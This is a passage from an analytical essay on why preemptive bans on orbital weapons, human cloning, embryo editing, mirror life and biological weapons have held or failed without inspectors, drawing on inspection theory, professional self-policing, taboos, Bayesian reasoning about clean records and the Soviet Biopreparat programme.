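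The last safeguard was that the United States could back out. William Foster, the head of ACDA, told the October meeting that the Joint Chiefs opposed accepting inspection in this case but that the United States did not want to lose the right to it. Rusk suggested stating that the government would inform the General Assembly if extraordinary events changed its view. He described a General Assembly resolution, which was not binding in any case, as the bottom of a ladder of obligations. The State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, an interdepartmental report written from the perspective of 1963, recommended keeping such weapons out of orbit for as long as the Soviet Union did. It also recommended continuing research, and considering deployment if the United States ever found an orbital weapon that promised a radical military advantage, provided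 that no binding agreement prohibited it, as one did four years later.

### Why inspectors can learn too much

Both superpowers were reluctant to accept inspections even where they wanted an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors can learn more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a military base to look for forbidden weapons may also find out how to attack it. In their view, this danger explains why rivals arm against each other even though both would be better off reaching the same balance of power without the expense. Without that danger, fear of cheating should not prevent an agreement, because either side could let in as many inspectors as the other wanted.

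Their model first asks when a state will keep a deal that its rival can monitor only from outside. With different symbols and without the discounting of future gains, the condition is

[s + (1 − s) × p] × L ≥ s × G − k

In this formula, s is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds within a given period, and k is the cost of the effort. G is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, and L is the most that the cheat could lose if the deal collapses. As before, p is the chance of detection. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the rival finds out, either because the effort succeeds and the new weapons become known, or because intelligence agencies detect an effort that has not yet succeeded.

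Suppose L is 20, G is 50 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, p must be at least about 11 percent for the deal to hold. If the chance is 30 percent, p must be at least 57 percent. So a deal on the same weapon needs far better monitoring when a state can build it quickly.

Where outside monitoring falls short, inspectors can raise the chance that a breach is seen. But inspections also teach the rival things that would help it in a war, and beyond some point it would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of openness meets both conditions, no agreement is possible.

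Iraq between 1990 and 2003 is their starkest example. It had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that had hidden the weapons and was also responsible for protecting his life. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

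Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, in which hawks reject any treaty that leaves room for cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block treaties mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are unsafe for the other side. Cold War evidence supports this fairly well. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman add in an appendix that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for their own country, because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. Careful design can ease the problem. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors at a Soviet missile factory use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

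Satellites were an unusually clear case of this problem, because the inspection that could prove compliance could also expose secrets. A warhead is easiest to find before launch, but an inspector who opened the nose cone of an American rocket might have found a secret camera. Exposing the satellites to verify one treaty could also have made others harder to verify, because by the early 1970s satellite photographs were good enough for the superpowers to limit their missile silos without inspectors.

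Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the orbital ban, and their theory accounts for only half of it. The theory explains why neither side wanted inspectors, but it also implies that a deal without them holds only when outside monitoring is good enough to offset the temptation to cheat. The Americans could not detect a warhead in orbit, so the temptation must have been small, at least for the few bombs that a state could have hidden. In *A Celestial Magna Carta*, another chapter of his book, Buono notes that many scholars go further and think the superpowers would never have signed if the weapons had been practical. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. That verdict seems too harsh, given how hard the Joint Chiefs fought for a loophole, but it is closer to the truth than the idea that satellites and radar enforced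 the ban by themselves.

### When outside observation is enough

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s show more clearly when outsiders can detect a breach. The great powers limited their largest warships without any inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the ships themselves. Battleships were enormous, looked unlike any civilian ship, and were usually built in open yards where spies and reporters could see them. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. Battleships also took years to build, so a rival that spotted a breach had time to build ships of its own. The same governments failed to limit air forces, partly because an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers and outsiders couldn't tell which it was preparing to make.

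A ban can therefore work without inspectors when a breach leaves visible signs, when the forbidden force takes a long time to build, and when the other parties can respond before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Atmospheric nuclear tests met these conditions almost perfectly, because the flash and debris revealed them, a single test changed little, and the other side could resume its own testing. Even then, observation only helps against a state that minds being seen. Good intelligence about shipyards could not stop Germany and Japan from abandoning the naval limits in the 1930s.

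Orbital bombs were likely to be noticed only in large numbers, and even that has become less likely. Porteous counts more than 48,600 tracked objects now in space, about a hundred times the upper figure that worried Wiesner. Counting also offers little protection against a weapon meant to destroy satellites, such as the one the United States accuses Russia of developing, because a single bomb might be enough. Porteous argues that modern sensors and satellites able to approach other satellites could now verify the ban, and that the remaining obstacles are political. Satellites can make such approaches, but she gives no example of anyone finding a warhead that way.

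Blinding lasers and cloning do not meet the conditions at all. A soldier can carry a laser, and a doctor can try to clone a person in an ordinary fertility clinic. No satellite or seismograph would detect either, so the people most likely to know about a breach are colleagues in the same unit or laboratory.

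## The view that scientists and doctors keep the bans

The third explanation for the bans' good record is that people with the necessary skills will not take part, or will make trouble for those who do. Anyone who wants to clone a person, for example, needs an embryologist, a fertility doctor, egg donors and a clinic. Professional policing means that scientists, doctors, journals, funders and employers refuse, expose or punish forbidden work. In the earlier inequality, refusal adds to the burdens (n), exposure raises the chance of detection (p), and punishment worsens the consequences of detection (c).

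The case for this explanation is strongest in medicine. Embryologists can recognise work that satellites can't detect. They spend years training under people who mostly think human cloning is wrong, and a scandal could end their careers. They also work in countries that never signed a treaty on cloning. If they really were united against it, a would-be cloner would have nobody to hire, and the lack of inspections would hardly matter.

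### What a profession can do to its members

Licences can stop forbidden work before it starts. A public regulator in Britain licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos, so a clinic that cloned a patient would lose its business and risk prosecution. Patent holders can set conditions too. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts controls important patents on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can change it. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), a magazine investigation, the institute's written licences forbid any use on the human germline, the eggs, sperm and early embryos through which changes pass to descendants. This condition mainly binds companies, because nonprofit institutions and government agencies need no written licence for internal research.

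Ethics boards also review medical experiments before the first patient enrols. But a board relies on what the researcher tells it, and it is no more independent than the hospital that appoints it. Funders can refuse to pay for a project. The US National Institutes of Health does not support gene editing in human embryos, as its director Francis Collins repeated in a 2018 statement quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Gene Editing* (2018). This policy matters a great deal to a university laboratory, but a researcher with a rich backer can mostly ignore it.

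Journals and employers usually act only after the experiment is over. A journal can refuse a paper and so deny its author the credit that most scientists work for. An employer can dismiss the scientist. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial*, from November 2026, describes a scientist in China who lost a job over the death of a child the year before, in a trial that did not involve embryos. Criminal law adds the threat of prison, but police rarely visit laboratories, so prosecutors need an insider to tell them what is happening.

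Scientists sometimes report misconduct by their colleagues. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk became a national hero for reporting that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. A former member of his laboratory took his doubts to a television programme, and investigators found that Hwang had fabricated the results. Hwang lost his professorship. The informant had to leave his hospital job and go into hiding for a time, which may have discouraged others from coming forward.

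### Citizens as inspectors

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to make reporting breaches a legal duty. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) proposed that citizens and insiders detect and report breaches, a method known as societal verification. He thought technical methods that were 90 to 95 percent effective would be enough for other weapons, but in a world without nuclear weapons, a state that hid even a few could blackmail everyone else.

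Under Rotblat's plan, every party would pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority, so that informing would no longer count as treason. Scientists would also set up watchdog organisations to keep a register of specialists and notice when somebody changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institute recruited more young physicists than its stated work required. The physicist Leo Szilard had suggested in 1961 that an accused government should pay the informant a million dollars, tax free. Rotblat worried that rewards would encourage false reports.

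Rotblat's main evidence that people would cooperate was a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In each country, at least half of respondents said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Across the survey, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But all six countries were democracies, and respondents took no risk by saying yes. Rotblat admitted that reporting would be harder under a dictatorship, though he argued that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He also proposed disregarding anonymous reports to keep out hoaxes, which would deter many of the people with most to fear from reporting.

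None of the four bans includes anything like this clause. An engineer who revealed a secret blinding laser would have to rely on national law for protection, and in many countries it would give none.

### How a weapon becomes taboo

People are more likely to refuse or report work they find abhorrent. Two political scientists have studied how that attitude forms around weapons and whether it restrains governments. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), asks why states came to treat poison gas as worse than explosives that tear people apart. He thinks a preemptive ban is part of the reason, and that the cruelty of gas and its military drawbacks can't fully explain it. At The Hague in 1899, before any army had a useful gas shell, governments renounced shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Few delegates thought they were giving up much, but the promise set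 gas apart from other weapons, and armies that used it in the First World War had to answer an accusation that nobody made about ordinary shells.

If Price is right, a promise that is shallow when states sign it can come to constrain them later. Downs and colleagues measure depth at the time of signing, so their measure would miss this change.

Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) looks at why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Fear of retaliation does not explain its restraint in Vietnam well, since North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, although American officials did worry about China and the Soviet Union. Tannenwald finds officials complaining of a moral barrier they wanted to remove. In March 1953, for example, President Eisenhower and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to go. Such complaints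 are unusually good evidence that officials felt the taboo, because people seldom complain about a constraint they do not feel. Tannenwald argues that public opinion restrained officials first and that later officials came to feel the taboo themselves.

The public's commitment may be weaker than this suggests. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about six in ten Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers. A taboo on using a weapon is also easier to enforce than one on secret research, because everyone would notice a nuclear strike. Stigma restrains researchers in a closed laboratory only if they find the work abhorrent themselves or expect somebody to reveal it.

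### Cloning since Dolly

Human cloning attracted a strong stigma as soon as it looked possible. In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's udder cell. They removed the nucleus from an egg, fused the egg with the udder cell, and used electricity to start it dividing. They obtained 29 embryos from 277 fused eggs, implanted the embryos in 13 ewes, and got one lamb.

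Less than a year later, European governments were signing the protocol against human cloning, and many countries went on to pass criminal laws. Britain's 2001 act set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, and France set a maximum of thirty in 2004. The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but they stalled in the Senate, where members disagreed over whether to also outlaw cloning embryos for research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says any attempt would need its permission, and several states have their own bans.

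A few people said they had tried to clone a human. In April 2002 the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori claimed that a patient was pregnant with a clone. That December a company called Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Its founders belonged to the Raelian movement, which believes that aliens created human life. A journalist had agreed to arrange DNA tests, but he gave up within days because he could not reach the family. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women without a lasting pregnancy.

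Comparing the child's DNA with the donor's would have confirmed a cloned birth, but nobody has ever produced such a comparison. If Zavos told the truth, however, professional disapproval did not stop him from trying, and his attempts failed for biological reasons.

The rival explanation is that cloning is inefficient, dangerous and not much wanted, and results from the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method support it. Researchers in Shanghai, who announced the births in January 2018, made 109 embryos from 127 eggs and put 79 of the embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Six became pregnant and two gave birth to healthy infants. At the same success rate, a human project would need about 64 eggs and about ten surrogates for each baby. Supplying the eggs would take roughly three to six donors if each gave between 10 and 20. Even that would not give most customers what they wanted, because the two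 monkeys were cloned from fetal cells. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, it put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates and got two live births, but both infants soon died.

Few people have a strong reason to accept such odds. Since 1992, doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many infertile men have genetic children without cloning. Others can use donated eggs or sperm. Much of the remaining demand would come from people who want to replace a dead child or copy themselves, but a clone would be a different person.

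Inefficiency alone has not stopped cloning where customers wanted it and the law allowed it. The first cloned dog, born in South Korea in 2005, took 1,095 embryos and 123 surrogates, yet companies now clone pets for tens of thousands of dollars. Nobody can use women as those scientists used dogs, partly because doctors, ethics boards and courts would object. Doctors, in turn, refuse largely because cloning is dangerous, so the two explanations overlap.

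The history of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) suggests that such refusals may not last. Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund the work in 1971, partly over ethical and safety concerns. A healthy baby was born through IVF in 1978, and the procedure became routine. The cloning record shows that doctors will avoid a dangerous procedure with few customers, but it is much weaker evidence that they would refuse a safe one that many people want.

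### He Jiankui and the people who knew

Gene editing is a harder test of this view. In November 2018 it became public that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos with CRISPR and that twin girls had been born from them. Chinese rules from 2003 banned clinics from starting pregnancies with genetically altered embryos, but the penalties were weak. Editing embryos is much closer to ordinary IVF than cloning is, so colleagues' reluctance mattered more.

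He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. He aimed to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein that the virus uses to enter immune cells, so that the children would resist infection. There was little medical need for this, because clinics can already wash the virus from sperm. One twin did not carry the change in both copies of the gene, so would not have been protected. His application for ethical approval had seven signatures, and a former director of his company chaired the ethics board. The hospital later said the board had never met and somebody had probably forged the signatures.

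The most detailed account of who knew is Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019). Ryan Ferrell, He's publicist, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was going on. Their reactions varied widely:

- Stephen Quake, He's former supervisor at Stanford, advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. On hearing of the pregnancy, he wrote that it was "quite an achievement".
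- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, told him that he was risking the child's health and asked not to be kept informed.
- Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor who had helped to write a national report on gene editing, spent at least half an hour in early 2018 telling him that it was wrong. Porteus assumed that he had dissuaded him, but the trial was already under way.
- William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried over several conversations to slow him down.
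- Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor, appears in a video of the first meeting at which couples discussed consent. Deem's lawyers say that he did not meet the parents of the edited children.

None of the sixty is publicly known to have alerted a regulator or the press to stop the work. If each had independently had a 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would have been about 95 percent. At 1 percent each, it would still have been about 45 percent. But people in such a circle do not act independently. Some supported He, others learned of the plan late, and anyone who knew that eminent scientists had been told could assume that one of them would deal with it.

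Several later explained their silence by pointing to uncertainty about He's intentions, according to Kofler's *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (2019). In Xconomy's *JK Told Me He Was Planning This* (2018), Porteus said that scientists need to respect one another's confidences, though he thought he might have asked someone senior for advice without naming He. Collins considered speaking up an ethical responsibility but not a legal one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Rotblat's proposed law would have made it a legal responsibility and specified whom to call.

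The twins were about a month old when Antonio Regalado, a reporter for *MIT Technology Review*, found descriptions of the project in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui had posted them himself, without telling his publicist. Medical journals generally expect authors to register their trials, so his wish for recognition probably gave him away. A scientist content to stay obscure might have kept the secret for years. By the time He Jiankui described his work at a conference in Hong Kong, another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

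More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling He Jiankui's work crazy, and his university soon dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China later made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

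The effect on others is harder to judge. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, but the health ministry called this premature and he is not known to have done so. A fertility clinic in Dubai wrote to He within days of his announcement to ask about training in embryo editing. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known. Deterrence could explain this, but so could the remaining technical problems. There may also be births that the public doesn't know about, since a circle of experts knew about He's work before the public did.

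### Companies that announce their plans

By 2025 some entrepreneurs no longer felt they had to hide. NPR (2025) reported that a company then called Manhattan Project was the first to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. Its founder, Cathy Tie, said she wanted to work openly. The company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. By September, Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another company, Preventive, has funding from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

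These companies are also finding qualified people. Undark reports that Preventive's advisers include a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University and one of the inventors of prime editing, a newer form of CRISPR that makes fewer unwanted changes. So n is falling, at least for work that stops before pregnancy.

In May 2025, three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November and urged regulators, funders, journal editors and scientific societies to deny recognition to anyone working outside established rules (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). A company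 with private investors and paying customers can do without a journal's recognition more easily than He Jiankui could.

The American barrier is mostly legal. For about a decade, Congress has used a provision in its annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to change the provision. Other companies have talked of going abroad, and Preventive has reportedly considered the United Arab Emirates. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, had already gone to Mexico for a procedure using a third person's mitochondrial DNA because American rules did not allow it. The baby's birth became public in 2016.

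Demand for embryo editing also looks different from demand for cloning. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders found fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States to couples who could not do this. But at a meeting of enthusiasts in California in 2025, Max Berry, a biotech entrepreneur, said that almost everyone in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar. Experts doubt that editing could make babies smarter, since intelligence depends on many genes and on upbringing. If it ever could, scientists and doctors would be withholding something that many parents wanted and could pay for, which they have never had to do with cloning.

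### Pauses that researchers imposed on themselves

Scientists have sometimes acted much earlier than they did with He. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health made these rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

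Nobody is known to have broken the pause, but it was easy to keep because it lasted only about seven months and the scientists who called for it always meant to resume the work. The later rules met more resistance. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost some of his grants after a newspaper exposed him. Asilomar also left a decision about public risk largely to the people who wanted to do the research. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, told Science that leaders who rely on such small expert groups share some responsibility for the He affair.

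The campaign against mirror life is a more recent example. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It might evade immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check, and so spread through people, crops and wildlife. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making one, as CNRS Le journal reported in *Alerte à la biologie miroir*. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

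Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no group is known to be trying to build a mirror cell, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts think that building one would take another 10 to 30 years. Researchers therefore give up little at present by holding back, but related research is useful and continues. Mirror versions of proteins can last longer in the body, which makes them promising drugs, and other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch. Together these fields could make a mirror cell feasible for someone who never intended to hold back. In March 2026 a scientific advisory board at the United Nations warned that falling costs could allow a wider range of people to try.

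This kind of restraint is easiest while few people can do the work. Berg could reach most of the relevant laboratories with a letter, and making a mirror bacterium would still require rare skills. Many people could already edit embryos, because clinics all over the world inject eggs and one entrepreneur has estimated the cost at a few thousand dollars. Publication also helps, since scientists who want credit must eventually describe what they did, whereas companies and weapons laboratories can keep their results secret.

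Shared training lets colleagues recognise forbidden work and agree on why it is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee how any one of them will behave. Early in 2017, He Jiankui told a meeting in California that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving CRISPR's safety problems. Within weeks he was applying for permission to create them.

For scientists and doctors to keep a ban, researchers must also depend on institutions that disapprove of the forbidden work. A university can dismiss a scientist and a regulator can close a clinic, but these threats are weaker when researchers can find private money or move to a more permissive country. When a government itself orders the forbidden work, researchers' dependence on the government helps keep the work secret. Soviet biologists who made germ weapons relied on the state for their salaries, laboratories and homes,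 and the outside world learned the scale of the programme only when some of them defected.

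## The view that a clean record may only be ignorance

For most of the 1980s, nobody had proved that any country was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the Soviet Union was breaking it on an enormous scale. Sceptics take this as a warning about every ban without inspectors. The other explanations depend on states having mostly complied. Sceptics doubt that we know this, because if nobody has the job of finding breaches, we should expect to hear of few, however many there are.

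### How much silence can tell us

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that a party to some ban is cheating. Let d be the chance that the world would have heard about it by now, and assume that nobody ever exposes an innocent party by mistake. If we have heard nothing, the chance that the party is cheating becomes

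0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

If 200 of 1,000 such parties cheat, and cheating comes to light nine times in ten, 180 cheats are exposed and 20 remain among the 820 parties with a clean record. Each of those 820 then has about a 2 percent chance of being a cheat. If cheating comes to light only one time in ten, 180 cheats remain among 980 clean records, and the chance is about 18 percent. That is close to the 20 percent chance for any party before its record is known, so a clean record is almost no evidence of compliance.

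The difference grows when the question is whether a whole ban has held. Suppose ten states could breach it, each decides independently, and all ten have clean records. The chance that all ten are complying is about 78 percent with good detection and about 13 percent with poor detection.

A long period without exposed violations is stronger evidence of compliance than a short one if each year brings a new, independent chance of exposure. If a cheat has a 10 percent chance of being exposed each year, twenty years without exposure reduce the original 20 percent probability of cheating to about 3 percent. But the chances are often not independent. A laboratory whose cover story satisfied everyone last year will probably satisfy them next year too, so its twentieth year without exposure adds very little evidence.

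Our initial estimate of the chance of cheating matters as much as the chance of detecting it. If selection has left a ban with parties that never wanted the banned technology, 1 percent may be a fairer initial estimate than 20, and after a clean record it stays at about 1 percent even if detection is poor. Our confidence then comes from what we believe about the parties' motives, and the clean record adds little to it.

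Nobody has measured d for any of these bans, but rough estimates are possible. Atmospheric nuclear tests are at or beyond the nine-in-ten end, as is a large force of orbital bombs. A single hidden bomb is near the other end, because American officials knew of no way to detect a warhead in orbit. Using blinding lasers in a major battle would leave soldiers with damaged retinas that doctors could examine, but a quiet sale of the lasers, which Protocol IV also forbids, might leave no trace. A flood caused by hostile weather modification would be obvious, but it might be impossible to show that an enemy had caused it. A secret attempt at cloning is also near the one-in-ten end, because most attempts would fail early and a healthy clone would look like any other child.

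### Why Britain and the United States accepted a ban they could not check

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and no other ban without inspectors has failed so badly. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its parties to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins in types or quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, and it required them to destroy any weapons they had. The ban was not preemptive, since the United States had already built weapons with the agents of anthrax and Q fever, among others, according to NTI's *United States Biological Overview*.

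Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons to avoid the deadlock over chemical ones. A draft was before the disarmament conference in Geneva by July 1969, when a member of Parliament asked whether the text could allow action before anyone complained. The minister, Fred Mulley, replied that no advance inspection could guarantee that there was no illicit manufacture, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament. He thought the more pressing problem was that nobody had investigated complaints after they were made.

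The American government was then reviewing its own germ weapons. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the findings in a top-secret paper. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. But they were unreliable and hard to control, and they took so long to work that retaliation in kind would achieve little. They would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The stocks decayed, and the paper put the cost of replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, at $800,000 a year. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

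The paper is less convincing about other countries. It describes intelligence on biological weapons as "necessarily very limited" and says that almost any industrial nation could make them. It then reports that no nation was known to regard them as important to its security. Officials were reassured by a lack of evidence, although by their own account they had little chance of finding any.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and decided to support the British draft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. Some months later he added toxins, a step that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Others could dispute the judgement that the programme had little military value. The review *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology points out that Nixon ended the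 programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of work, and a general in another country could have looked at the same results and wanted more.

In Parliament in April 1972, the minister Joseph Godber praised the new treaty for prohibiting possession in all circumstances, according to Hansard (1972). Its enforcement provisions were much weaker. A party that suspected another of a violation could consult that state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

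### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. It signed the convention on the first day and agreed to be one of its official custodians, along with Britain and the United States. Within about two years its leaders had secretly expanded the work and set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. Biologists had persuaded them that new genetic engineering techniques could produce better weapons, such as antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

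By the late 1980s the programme employed perhaps 60,000 people at dozens of sites run by Biopreparat and several ministries. The figure is uncertain, partly because many of them also did ordinary medical or agricultural research. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war had come. The planners were also preparing plague and smallpox.

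An anthrax outbreak nearly exposed the programme in April 1979, killing at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Rumours of an accident at a military laboratory reached the West within months. In March 1980 the United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed illegally sold meat from infected animals.

This story was reasonable, because anthrax occurs naturally among livestock in the region and people do catch it from meat. Suppose an analyst began with the 18 percent suspicion left by poor detection, and thought such an outbreak beside a military laboratory was ten times more likely if the laboratory was making weapons. Her suspicion would rise to about 69 percent, which is enough to alarm a government but not to convince its allies. Meselson, whom the American government consulted, found the Soviet account plausible for years, and in 1988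 Soviet doctors toured the United States to present it.

There was better evidence in Sverdlovsk, where two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes when the KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records. The samples showed damage deep in the chest, which indicates that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In the early 1990s Meselson and his team went to the city and worked out where the victims had been during the day on Monday, 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military compound, and sheep and cattle had died further along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the human deaths.

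By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and its secret programme had become known. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a programme about ten times as large as Western intelligence had assumed. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged early in 1992 that his country had not been carrying out the convention, and in May he told a newspaper that military research had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In a declaration to the United Nations that year, Russia dated the end of its offensive work to March 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect.

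### Why nobody knew

American officials had judged that germ weapons were worth little to the United States (a low g in the earlier inequality) and assumed that the Soviet leadership would agree. This mistake is easy to make about a secret programme, because the evidence that would correct it is also secret. Alibek recalled that he and his Soviet colleagues had believed the Americans were still making the weapons in secret, so Nixon's renunciation had little influence on the people who most needed to be persuaded.

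Satellites helped little because they could photograph only the buildings, and even a photograph of the equipment inside would not have shown whether a plant was violating the convention. A plant that grows bacteria for vaccines has much the same tanks, dryers and air filters as one that grows them for bombs. The convention permits work for protective and peaceful purposes, so whether a plant violates it depends on the quantity of bacteria and what the owner means to do with them.

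Tens of thousands of people knew some part of the truth, and many of them were doctors and biologists whose professions condemned such weapons. Yet for fourteen years after the convention took effect, none of them gave the outside world an account that settled the matter. Biopreparat divided the work so that many employees saw only a small part of it. Those who saw more needed the state's permission to travel, and their families would remain behind. Abramova and Grinberg bravely hid their samples, but they could not safely publish until the government had fallen. Joseph Rotblat hoped citizens would report breaches, but they needed somewhere to report them, and in Sverdlovsk the nearest authority was confiscating the files.

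*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the convention with four other security arrangements as models for agreements on AI, and concludes that verification is essential. The Soviet case is much of its evidence that a treaty without verification is weak. The case does support that conclusion, but the Soviet Union already had germ weapons when it signed, along with the staff, test sites and generals who wanted to keep them. A state bound by a preemptive ban would have to build all of this from nothing, so it would have more chances to be caught and fewer officials with a reason to cheat.

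### Thirty years of trying to add inspectors

The convention's parties began to fill the gap in 1986, when they agreed to exchange information each year about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many never sent any, and the Soviet Union took part while its programme was at its height. In 1995 the parties started to negotiate a binding protocol. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare relevant sites, allow visits to some of them, and accept investigations of suspected breaches.

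That July the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. They had a point about cheating, since bacteria can be grown in small buildings and a fermenter can be cleaned before inspectors arrive. Drug companies also had secrets worth stealing, so this is another case where inspectors might learn too much. But the United States offered no other means of verification.

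Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers compliance and verification, including possible binding measures, and the conference's president, Leonardo Bencini, said no issue would be excluded, as Dando and Whitby (2024) report. The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block it.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is a series of daily reports on the August 2026 negotiations in Geneva. By the end of that month the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of their final report's text. They are not bound by any part of the report until they accept all of it. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the wording on legally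 binding measures.

Even if the draft were adopted in full, there would be no inspectors soon, because it proposes a further working group to discuss verification. In August the delegates were still arguing about what that group might discuss and whether the outcome could be binding. Bencini warned them that the whole process risked "imploding" without agreement in December. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

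### Whether inspections would have found the programme

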